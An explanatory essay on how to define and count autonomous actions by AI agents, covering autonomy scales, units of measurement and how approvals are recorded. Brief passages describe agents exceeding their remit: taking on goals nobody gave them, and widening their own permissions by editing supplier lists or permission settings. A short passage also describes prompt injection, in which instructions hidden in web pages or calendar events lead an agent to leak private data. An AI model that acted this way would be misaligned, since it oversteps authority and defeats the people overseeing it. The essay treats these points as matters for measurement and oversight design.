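# Defining an autonomous AI action for measurement purposes

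## What it means for an AI agent to act on its own authority

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most current agents are built around a large language model, as chatbots are. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which changes nothing until a person acts on it, an agent's output can directly change a database or a bank balance. Organizations that deploy agents therefore have to decide who approves what, and anyone measuring how much AI does "on its own" first has to find out what they decided.

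The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is awkward for measurement because it requires independence, so a study of how independent agents are would partly assume its answer. Anthropic's own study of usage, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses a simpler test, which is whether the system has tools that let it act. This test is better suited to counting because tool use leaves a record, while independence usually has to be inferred.

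### The loop, and one invoice

An agent works in a loop. A person or another program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model then produces either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a request to run one of those tools with particular inputs. The model cannot run the tool itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, runs it and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call. OpenAI describes the loop in its coding agent, Codex, as the core logic connecting the user, the model and the tools. The number of passes varies widely. In Anthropic's examples for developers, a question about which files a folder holds takes two or three passes, while reworking a program's authentication code and updating the tests can take dozens of tool calls.

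Approval of a tool call happens between the request and its execution. Developers can add code there that blocks the call, alters it, or prompts a person to approve or reject it. If nothing stops the request, the tool runs.

Supplier invoices are a good everyday example because Microsoft already sells an agent that processes them in its accounting software, Business Central. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent picks up a supplier's emailed PDF from the mailbox, extracts the names and amounts, looks for the supplier in the company's records, suggests how to book each line and writes a draft. After a human supervisor reviews the draft, the agent turns it into a purchase invoice. The agent does not pay the supplier, but a hypothetical version that did could handle each invoice in six steps: fetch the email, extract the data, look up the supplier, compare the invoice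 with the original order, write the draft and pay.

Each of the six is an action, one step that reads or changes something outside the model. An action is often one tool call, but a single call can also run a script that pays forty suppliers, and an agent that clicks through screens may need several calls to enter one draft. A task is a piece of work with a stated goal, made up of one or more actions. Here, the task is handling the whole invoice, from email to payment. Microsoft also counts each invoice as one task, so an email with three PDFs attached produces three agent tasks. A workflow is a chain of tasks that together produce a result for the organization. In this example, the workflow might include ordering the goods, confirming the delivery, paying the invoice and reconciling the bank statement, with people doing some of the tasks and agents the rest.

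### Capability, autonomy and authority

People often confuse three properties of an AI agent. Capability is what the agent could do if nobody stopped it. Autonomy is how far it works without direction. Authority is what it is allowed to put into effect.

The Payables Agent has a high degree of autonomy but little authority. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* reasonably describes the product as autonomous, since the agent monitors the mailbox without prompting and the model selects each step from what is on the page instead of following a path programmed in advance. But administrators set the permissions that limit what the agent can access, and it never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. Microsoft's overview marks several human steps that the company intends to make optional in time, depending on configuration. When a customer switches one of them off, the agent gains authority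 without any change in its capability.

An agent can also have low capability and high autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. A simple program with standing permission to pay every electricity bill under $500, without anyone checking the payments, is just as limited in ability but has much more authority.

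Industry also provides the opposite case, an agent that is capable of more than it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two systems at ExxonMobil, their employer. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. By their assessment, it could run the whole repair from a stated goal, but the company has a supervisor approve consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It could carry out tasks, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues compare both systems to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still has to ask first. These two cases, from one company and rated on its own scale,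 establish that a gap between capability and authority exists, but not how common it is.

Anthropic has tried to show that there is generally a wide gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was only about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the model spent working, so a model that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would produce both numbers without any gap in autonomy.

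The terms are less settled than the distinction. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a study of supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) use them much as above, with authority determining which decisions an agent may make and autonomy describing how independently it makes them. Zheng and colleagues instead call the permission side "allowed autonomy". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how control and approval are divided between human and agent, and "agency" for how far the agent's operations reach. It also treats reversibility as part of agency, which seems right, because whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. A bank transfer, for example, is just as hard to recall when a person has approved it.

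### Five levels, named for the user

The scale other authors borrow most often is by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name each of the five levels after the role left to the user. They treat the level as a design choice, so the same model with the same tools on the same computer can be at any level. Their running example is an agent that researches an economics report; the last column below applies the levels to invoices.

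| Level | User's role | What the user does | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk processes the invoice and has the agent extract the totals |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk checks orders while the agent writes drafts, which the clerk can edit |
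| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes | The agent works through the pile and asks how to book an unfamiliar cost |
| L4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent stops only for a missing password or a large payment |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything |

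"Autonomy" here covers both direction and approval. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on this scale, even if it works out the steps between consultations well by itself. Other scales separate the two, or measure only one. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls, from none at all up to writing and running new code. The Payables Agent would rank near the top, since the model determines which step comes next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from autonomy, and its scale from A0 to A4 grades how independently the action can proceed. The same product would be at A2, the middle level, where a consequential action needs human approval first. Both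 placements are reasonable, so a level means very little unless its scale is named.

Even on a single scale, an agent's autonomy level doesn't show how many of its actions a person approved. Suppose two companies run the same L4 agent, and both require a clerk to approve any payment above $10,000. Each company receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 20 are above the limit at the first company and 600 at the second. People therefore approve 2% of the agent's payments at the first company and 60% at the second.

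Real products complicate this further because most do not have a single level. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation can be L1 and a "deep research" mode L3 to L5. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, runs at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent and at L5 once automatic triggers start that agent. The team worked from public documentation and did not test the agents' behavior, so their levels describe what a product allows, which may differ from how customers use it. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds this variation into its scheme by letting the same actor receive a different level depending on the task, the context and the rules of the collaboration.

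Users also change the settings. Claude Code asks every user to approve each action by default, but Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent can qualify as L4 even if its approver is another AI model and no person has approved anything.

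The Knight First Amendment Institute version of the essay proposes finding an agent's autonomy level by first running it on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent misses a chosen success rate, testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The level is the least involvement the agent needs to pass. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's own argument that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent that passes alone is rated L5 even if its owner makes it ask before every payment. The test measures how much help an agent needs, so measuring how much approval it actually got requires records of its use.

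### A definition for counting

Counting autonomous actions requires a definition that applies to each individual action. A workable one is that an action is autonomous if it takes effect without an approval that the counting rule accepts, either of the action itself or of a unit containing it. The counting rule specifies which approvals make a unit count as approved by a human.

"Takes effect" excludes a payment that an agent proposes and a clerk refuses. It also means that approval has to come before the effect. If a clerk finds a wrong payment the next morning, that review is useful, but the payment still went out unapproved. "A unit containing it" covers a payment that a clerk approves as part of a whole invoice, without seeing it as a separate request.

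The definition does not depend on the agent's capability or its skill in finding its own way. A fixed script that pays a bill and an agent that spends an hour hunting for the missing order count the same if neither had an accepted approval. The definition does not depend on supervision either, so an action can be autonomous while somebody watches it happen. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. A high autonomous share (the fraction of units that take effect without an accepted approval) is therefore not in itself evidence of neglect.

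The definition leaves two choices open, and the first is which unit to count. Suppose the six-step invoice agent handles 100 invoices in a day, taking 600 actions, and a clerk approves only the payments. If only an approval of the action itself counts, 500 of the 600 actions took effect without one, and the autonomous share is 83%. If the unit is the invoice, and the clerk's approval counts as a sign-off on the whole invoice before any money moves, the share is zero. Researchers tend to choose the unit for reasons that have little to do with approval. Anthropic analyzes individual tool calls from its business customers because it cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions. Trumpler and colleagues use the task as the smallest unit because they want to compare systems built on different software.

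The second choice is the counting rule, which determines which forms of authorization count as human approval. People authorize an agent's work one action at a time, by the finished task, in batches, or through a rule set in advance. Suppose the company lets the agent pay any invoice under $1,000 from a known supplier. Of the next 100 invoices, 80 qualify, and the clerk approves the other 20 as before. The autonomous share of invoices is 80% if a standing rule does not count as human approval, and zero if it does.

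## Choosing what to count: actions, tasks or workflows

An approval may cover one payment, one invoice or a month of bookkeeping. The table compares six possible units to count. A "change" here means an action that alters something outside the model, not one that only reads.

| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Every request the agent makes | Whether anything changed, and why | The harness's log |
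| Change | Effects that could do damage | Reading, and the reasons for the effect | The log, plus records from the system that changed |
| Decision | Who chose the goal and the method | How many times the agent acted on the choice | The full transcript, including the person's messages |
| Task | Whether the work reached its goal, and who signed it off | How many steps it took and how risky they were | A goal, a start and an end for each task |
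| Session | One continuous exchange between person and agent | Where one task stops and the next begins | A shared identifier on every event |
| Workflow | The result for the organization, including people's work | Which parts ran without a person | Records from several systems, in order |

### Tool calls and changes

Tool calls are the easiest unit to count because the harness handles every call and can log it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for such logs, has one type of record for running a tool and another for starting an agent. Its list of standard operations has no entry for a task, so a company that wants to count tasks has to add its own labels.

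Counting tool calls gives equal weight to very different actions. Listing the files in a folder and wiring $50,000 each count as one call. Work that takes many small calls also makes up a disproportionate share of any total, as Anthropic acknowledges about the sample of calls in its February 2026 study.

The word "step" is also ambiguous. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, defines an "agent step" as one call to the model, and distinguishes steps triggered by a user's input from those triggered by a tool's result. Economists use "step" for a piece of work such as drafting a report, which might take an agent dozens of model calls. Readers can learn little from a claim that an agent "took 40 steps without help" unless they know which kind of step was counted.

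Counting only actions that change something removes much of the noise. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which directly modify something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, Stein measured usage by downloads and could not observe whether agents then called the tools. Much of the shift also came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, which can read a page in one call and submit a form in the next. The 65% therefore describes what people equipped their agents to do. The share of calls that changed something could be well above or below that figure, and measuring it requires classifying each call.

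### Decisions

Tool calls and changes don't show who made the choices. Suppose the invoice agent books a bill for a boiler part as a repair instead of as equipment. That choice affects the company's reported profit, but in the log the draft has the same form as the one for the stationery bill. The agent may not have made the choice, since a clerk may have settled it weeks earlier with an instruction about boilers.

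Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) attempts to count decisions directly. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript, listed its meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of planning and of execution decisions for each session.

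On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. Combining these shares into one figure requires knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. In a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, the user would make 7.5 of the 25 decisions, or 30%. With 20 planning and 5 execution decisions, the user would make 15 of the 25, or 60%. The execution share also depends on which decisions count as "meaningful", and there is no natural threshold for that. A classifier that listed every choice of variable name would find far more decisions by Claude than one that listed only choices a programmer might argue about.

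Actions per prompt rise, as one would expect, when Claude makes more of the decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. The figure was about eight where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But actions per prompt also depend on the user's expertise. Claude took about five per prompt for users whom the model rated as novices and 12 for experts. Part of that gap reflects differences in the work they do. After controls for the type of work, its value, occupation and other factors, each step up the five-level expertise scale came with about 9% more actions. A rising action count can therefore mean that users know better what to ask for, rather than that they have stopped making decisions.

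The attribution is hard to check because no automatic record exists of who decided what. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labeled as creating or modifying code, but that tests only the label for the type of work. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a low bar, and cautions that even human readers may not reliably label transcripts this long and complicated. The split between planning and execution is wide enough that moderate labeling errors would probably not reverse it, but a change of a few points from one quarter to the next would be much less convincing.

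The study also leaves out "headless" use, in which Claude Code is launched with a single prompt, often by an automated pipeline. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Including it would probably lower the share of execution decisions made by humans. The effect on planning decisions is harder to predict, since the prompt may lay out the whole plan.

Claude can make a decision without acting autonomously. Under Claude Code's default settings, the user may well have approved a command that Claude chose. Claude makes 80% of execution decisions, but that figure measures only who chose, and a person consented to an unknown share of those decisions.

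### Tasks, sessions and workflows

Tasks match the way people usually assign and approve work, but the organization chooses their boundaries. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds this choice into an economic model, where production is a sequence of steps and a task is a block of neighboring steps that the firm assigns to one worker. The paper gives the example of a data scientist's job with five steps: defining a business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. In one arrangement, the data scientist does the first and last steps, while AI does the middle three as a chain and the data scientist checks only the draft report. This groups the five steps into three tasks. AI completes two of the steps (fetching and analysis) without anyone reviewing the output, but it completes none of the three tasks on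 its own, because a person takes part in each.

The model also gives a reason to expect the two counts to diverge. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the final output takes the same effort however long the chain is, so the only downside of adding a step is some loss of reliability, while giving that step to a person adds another checkpoint. As AI becomes more reliable, firms gain by lengthening the chains. If the data scientist's employer later moved the first step into the chain, unreviewed steps would rise from two to three, but tasks without a person would stay at zero, so a company that reported only tasks would show no change.

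There is some evidence for such chains. AI-performed steps were next to each other far more often than expected by chance, both in business processes that practitioners documented and in occupational task lists that a language model put in order. This shows where firms use AI, but not where people check the output.

Sessions are easier to identify than tasks. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells customers to put the same conversation identifier on every event in an agent's conversation, so a program can group the events. But a session begins and ends when somebody opens and closes a conversation, and it may contain several tasks or only part of one. In the June study, Anthropic assigned each session the single type of work that best described it, so a session spent fixing a bug and then planning a new feature counts under only one of them. Agents that run in the background, such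 as one that watches a mailbox all day, barely have sessions.

A session is still the right unit for risks that come from combinations of tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives the example of a tool that searches emails, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes dangerous when the same session also exposes the agent to untrusted content and gives it a way to send information out. An attacker can then hide instructions in a web page or calendar event that trick the agent into sending private data to a stranger, even though each call may look normal on its own.

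Counting workflows requires the most records, because workflows include human work and depend on its sequence. O*NET, the US database of occupations that many studies of AI and jobs use, lists tasks without their sequence, so Demirer and colleagues had to take it from an industry framework of business processes or have a language model generate it. A single company can get a better record of the sequence from the event logs of its own ordering and accounting systems. Honeycomb includes "invoke_workflow" among the operations that an agent can log, but that record covers only the software's part of the work and would miss a manager's approval of an order by phone.

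### Rules for the hard boundaries

Reading should count as an action, but in a separate column from changes, which matter more and can be obscured by the number of reads. In the invoice example, four of the six steps only read. If the clerk approves only payments, leaving out the reads lowers the autonomous share from 83% to 50%. To help separate reads from changes, the Model Context Protocol standard has optional labels that let a developer mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, as safe to call again with the same inputs, or as reaching outside its own environment. The standard assumes the worst case on all four for a tool with no labels. The same default suits counting, so an unlabeled tool should be counted as making changes until someone shows otherwise. The labels come from whoever supplies the tool and can be false, so a tool marked read-only may still delete files.

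A read that reveals private information to someone who did not have it belongs with the changes, because restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure. In the February study, a model rated the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications.

When an agent retries an action, it is sensible to count effects rather than attempts. If a payment request fails twice and succeeds the third time, the agent made one change with three calls. If two of the requests succeed, it made two changes, and the clerk's approval of one payment does not cover the other. This can happen in practice because an agent may not know whether its first attempt worked. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers, code that Claude has written stops waiting for a tool's result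 after about four minutes and receives an error, and Claude then typically retries the call. A bank that took five minutes to confirm a transfer could therefore receive the instruction twice. Whether it pays twice depends on how the payment tool handles repeats, so the count has to come from the bank's records. The number of attempts is still worth recording, since a jump in retries often means that something is broken.

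A script that makes a thousand changes should count as one script and a thousand changes, linked in the record. The changes count separately because any one of them can be wrong: one supplier may get the wrong amount while the other 999 get the right one. The script counts too because it is what a person could have approved, and because the model may have made only one choice. In Anthropic's example of programmatic tool calling, a single script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who went over budget, so the model never processes the individual results. The record of each lookup includes the identifier of the script run that made it, and each lookup counts toward the customer's usage limits. If an agent instead writes an ordinary script that contacts a database directly, without going through logged tools, the harness records one call and the thousand changes appear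 only in the database's log. It helps to count changes to objects that people outside the software team would recognize, such as payments or customer records, because one payment may involve a dozen technical writes.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of the work. Its actions belong to the task that it was started for. Whether an agent starts one can depend on small details. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, georgesung recorded what Claude Code sends to its model. When asked to "tell me about this codebase", the main agent started a sub-agent to explore the files. Its built-in instructions tell it to delegate broad searches but to run searches for a specific file itself. If a company left out sub-agents, its count of actions would therefore fall when users asked broader questions. Starting the sub-agent should not count as a separate change, because the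 same work would then be counted twice. If the sub-agent belongs to another company, the request to it is an action by the first company's agent, and what happens next belongs in the other company's figures. A total covering both companies should include each effect once.

The records linking parent and sub-agent calls are often poor. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an issue filed with an open-source web publishing project, describes links that rely on an undocumented naming convention. Each dashboard has to rebuild the grouping, and a recent update introduced a new label that no existing dashboard reads. Measuring time instead does not avoid the problem, because sub-agents working in parallel finish sooner. The measured minutes of unattended work could fall while the amount of work done unattended rose.

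Agents also break up their own work, and each piece may appear in a log as a task. An agent that split every invoice into six subtasks would then appear to do six times as much work. A task should instead begin when a goal arrives from outside the agent, whether from a person, a schedule or an event such as an incoming invoice. It should end when the agent delivers the result or gives up, or when a person replaces the goal. Subtasks that serve the goal count as part of the same task. So does work that follows a person's correction, even though the correction would start a new "request" under TraceLab's definition, which runs from one user input to the agent's final response.

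Sometimes an agent adopts a goal that nobody gave it. Its extra work counts as a new task if the original goal would still be met without it. Looking up an invoice's missing order number is part of the original task, because the invoice cannot go through without it. Writing to the supplier to negotiate a discount is a new task, and the record should show that the agent started it. Reports should list such tasks separately, because a person who approved the invoice did not approve the negotiation.

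### Combining small units into larger ones

Someone who has counted tasks can use one of three rules to work out how many workflows are autonomous. Under the "any" rule, a workflow is autonomous if at least one of its tasks took effect without an accepted approval. Under the "all" rule, it is autonomous only if every task did. The "proportion" rule scores each workflow by the fraction of its tasks that did.

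If the data scientist's five steps are the units, and checking the final draft does not count as approving the steps before it, the workflow is autonomous under "any", not autonomous under "all", and 40% autonomous under "proportion". The proportion rises to 67% if it covers only the three steps that AI carried out, so anyone publishing a proportion has to state whether the denominator includes work that people did themselves.

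The "any" and "all" shares also depend on how finely each workflow is divided. If each of *n* tasks independently has the same chance *p* of going through unapproved, the "any" share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ and the "all" share is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 20% and five tasks, 67% of workflows are autonomous under "any" and 0.03% under "all". Dividing the same work into ten tasks, each still with a 20% chance, raises the "any" share to 89%. Real tasks are unlikely to be independent. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. If approvals follow the same pattern, the "any" share will be lower than the formula gives and the "all" share higher, possibly by a lot.

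The proportion is steadier, but averaging it across workflows can hide workflows in which people approve nothing. For example, two companies might each run ten workflows of ten tasks. At the first, people approve five tasks in every workflow. At the second, people approve every task in five workflows and none in the other five. Both companies report 50%, but under the "all" rule the first has no autonomous workflows and the second has five. Similarly, the June study's average was about ten actions per prompt, but roughly 1 session in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

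Where the approvals fall in a workflow also matters. Suppose people approve two tasks out of ten. If they approve the fifth and the tenth, the agent never completes more than four tasks in a row without a check, and someone sees the result before it goes out. If they approve only the first two, the remaining eight run unchecked. The proportion of unapproved tasks is 80% either way, but reporting the longest unapproved run alongside it distinguishes the two cases.

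### Which unit suits which question

The best unit for measuring exposure to error is the change, with each effect of a script counted separately. Counting tool calls includes too much harmless reading, and counting tasks gives a one-line correction the same weight as a database migration. The number of scripts is also useful, because changes made by the same faulty code tend to be wrong together. A thousand unapproved changes made by one script therefore require a different precaution than a thousand unrelated ones.

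Decisions are the unit to count when measuring how far an agent displaces human judgment, because the other units can mislead badly. A clerk who signs off fifty finished invoices has approved every task, yet may not have considered how the agent booked any of the costs. Separating planning decisions from execution decisions is useful because organizations usually care about one more than the other. A software firm may be glad to let an agent choose file names but unwilling to let it define when a product is finished. Counting decisions this way requires full transcripts and a classifier whose labels somebody has checked. Where only tool logs exist, it is better to leave the question of displacement open than to infer judgment from the number of clicks.

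If the purpose is to establish who answers for a result, the unit should be whatever somebody accepts, which is normally the task. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that produce posters, software and other deliverables, similarly uses the delivered product and the criteria for accepting it as its unit of analysis, however many agents worked on it. When a result passes through several departments, counting workflows under the "all" rule is more informative because it identifies the chains in which nobody accepted anything along the way. The approval records for those chains contain no name, so the organization has to make someone responsible before anything goes wrong.

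## Recording who authorized what: single actions, tasks, batches and standing rules

An approval record should show what a person agreed to, because a name alone means little. If a clerk is named as approving a $900 payment, the clerk may have checked the payee and amount just before the money moved (per-action approval), signed off the whole invoice (per-task sign-off), accepted a list of 200 payments at once (batch approval), or agreed in January that the agent could pay anything under $1,000 (standing authorization).

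They differ mainly in how much of the action is settled when the person says yes. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a convenient notation for this. They write an action as six parts:

*a* = (*op*, *obj*, *content*, *actor*, *tool*, *t*)

The notation has six parts: the operation, its object, the information it carries, the role or person acting, the tool and the time. For the clerk's payment, these might be pay (operation), invoice 4417 (object), $900 to a particular account (information), the agent acting for the accounts department (actor), the bank's payment service (tool) and Tuesday at 10:14 (time). Armesto and Kolb use the notation to show that the same text can be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a sent message. It is just as useful for approvals, because each form of approval fixes some of the parts and leaves the agent to fill in the rest.

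### One action at a time

In per-action approval, the harness holds a tool call and shows the person a permission prompt with the proposed inputs. The person decides shortly before the call would take effect, and the approval covers only that call. Everything except the exact time is settled when the person approves, so little can change before the call runs.

The effect of an approved action can still change before it runs, though. If the call names a supplier instead of a bank account, and somebody edits that supplier's bank details before the payment runs, the money goes to an account the clerk never saw. The same problem affects commands that run files. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post about the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak point out that a command like "python script.py" may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file. A person who approves the command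 without opening the file has approved little more than a file name. The record should therefore include a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents), so an auditor can check whether the version that ran was the one on disk when the person approved it.

One approved action can also start a lot of work. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where agents help scientists write and run large computations on shared computers. By default, the agent must ask before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. In one case, an agent repaired a failed reconstruction of telescope images of a black hole and resubmitted it as a run of 55 jobs. The permission system counts such a submission as one action, while the scheduler that allocates the computers counts 55 jobs. If each job is counted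 as an action, approving the submission is closer to a task sign-off, and the record should link all 55 jobs to that approval.

A prompt can leave the fullest record of any form of approval: the request, the answer, the time of each and the person's name. Real systems often keep less. In Thareja and colleagues' service, agents run under the user's own identity, so the audit trail lists an agent's jobs as the user's. This makes someone answerable for every job, as intended, but it also means an analyst can't tell from the scheduler's log whether the scientist or the agent submitted a job. The service always keeps usage measures such as the duration of tool calls, but it keeps the calls' inputs only for users who opt in. For everyone else, an analyst could count the calls but not tell what anyone had approved.

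### Whole tasks, before or after the work

A person can approve a whole task before the work starts, by approving the plan, or after it ends, by approving the result. Logs often record these two different kinds of approval the same way, as "task approved".

Someone who approves an agent's plan usually settles the operation and perhaps the object, but leaves the content and the tool open, partly because the plan is loosely worded. Armesto and Kolb note that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for permission to send it. A more detailed plan fixes that problem, but it can't settle choices that depend on facts nobody has yet. Suppose a clerk approves the plan "find the order, correct the difference, pay the invoice". If the agent then finds two orders that could match and corrects the invoice to fit one of them, the agent has chosen which correction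 to make, although the clerk approved making one.

Someone who approves a result sees the content before it goes out. This is much stronger consent to the content, but it covers only effects held until the approval. If the agent emailed the supplier while preparing the invoice, a later sign-off cannot cover that email. The result may also not show how the agent produced it. In one of Armesto and Kolb's examples, an answer is correct but relies on an out-of-date policy document, and a reviewer could easily accept it.

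The choice of unit changes the autonomous share considerably. Suppose an agent makes eight changes while settling a disputed invoice, and its plan named five of them. If the clerk approved the plan, the other three changes took effect without approval, so the autonomous share is 38%. If the clerk instead approved the finished invoice, and only the posting and the payment waited for that approval, the other six changes took effect without approval, so the share is 75%. If the unit is the whole task, both cases can be reported as 0%.

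An organization can use a plan approval as evidence only if it keeps the plan's text and compares later actions with it. A change the plan doesn't mention remains unapproved, even if it helped finish the task. When a person approves a result, the main risk is that the agent edits it afterward, so the log needs fingerprints of both the approved version and the version that went out.

### Many items with one yes

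*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attitudes to AI agents, opens with an invented morning in which Maya's agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner recipe. She approves all four with a single tap. The four items carry very different risks, and the tap doesn't show whether she looked at the flight as closely as the recipe. If the agent had already rebooked the flight, as the wording suggests, her tap came too late to count as approval of that change.

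In batch approval, a person sees a list or a summary of it and makes a single decision that covers every item. Some software then logs a separate approval for each item, which makes a batch look like a series of individual decisions. Identical timestamps are a good clue that approvals came from one batch, but it is better to give each batch an identifier and record its size.

The items in a batch should also be fixed when it is approved. If a manager approves "the 200 invoices on this list", the list is a batch. If the manager approves "all invoices due on Friday" and suppliers can keep sending them until Friday, the approval covers invoices that didn't exist when it was given and should be recorded as a standing rule.

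Large batches lead people to sample. Suppose a clerk opens 10 of 200 invoices, finds nothing wrong and approves them all. The clerk has approved 10 invoices on inspection and 190 on the inference that they resemble the 10. That inference is weak. If *k* of *N* invoices are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. With 10 wrong invoices among the 200, a sample of 10 comes up clean 59% of the time. The clerk would have to open 51 to bring that below 5%. The calculation also assumes a random sample, and people tend to open whatever is at the top of the screen.

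Sampling can be sensible, but the person is approving an acceptable error rate for the batch, not the content of each payment. In this example, the autonomous share is zero if the whole batch counts as approved and 95% if only the invoices the clerk opened do. Calculating both figures requires a record of which items the person opened. The record should also include how the person chose them and what happened after an error turned up, since correcting one bad invoice and releasing the other 199 is very different from sending back the batch.

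### Rules set in advance

With standing authorization, the person approves a rule and never sees the individual action. The rule might be an allowlist of commands or suppliers, a spending limit, or a policy that combines several conditions. The person may agree to it months before the agent uses it, and it then covers every action that fits.

Nearly everything else can change while a standing rule is in force. The number of invoices may triple, or the company may switch the agent to a different model. A rule can also widen without anyone editing it. If the agent may pay "known suppliers", whoever can add a supplier to the company's records, which could include the agent itself, can extend what the agent is allowed to do. In Thareja and colleagues' service, agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's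 home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings.

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that agreed rules permit a delegation envelope. In symbols, leaving out the time subscripts,

*D*(*K*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}.

*A* is the set of actions available to the agent, *K* is the agreed rules, and *D* is the set of actions in *A* that the agent may take without asking. The Greek letters are yes-or-no tests. An action must serve the task as specified (σ), rest on permitted evidence (ε), follow a permitted method (π) and lie within the authority of whoever is acting (ι). An action that fails any of these tests is outside the envelope.

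The running example is an agent that has to rebook a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may place a hold on a new fare by itself if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive, and if the flight data is less than 15 minutes old. If it holds a domestic seat in the same cabin for an extra $150, using a price from 40 minutes ago, it meets the conditions for authority but not the one for evidence. A company that logs only its spending limits would record that hold as authorized.

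Real rules often contain conditions that no program can check exactly, such as whether this is the trip the traveler meant. For those cases Armesto and Kolb replace the yes-or-no version with a probability:

*D*^α(*K*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))}

*R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. If the estimated probability that all four tests are met is 95%, the agent might be allowed to hold a fare, where the threshold is 90%, but not to buy the ticket, where it is 99%. A model will usually make that estimate, so the record needs to include both the person who wrote the rule and the model used to determine whether the action falls under it.

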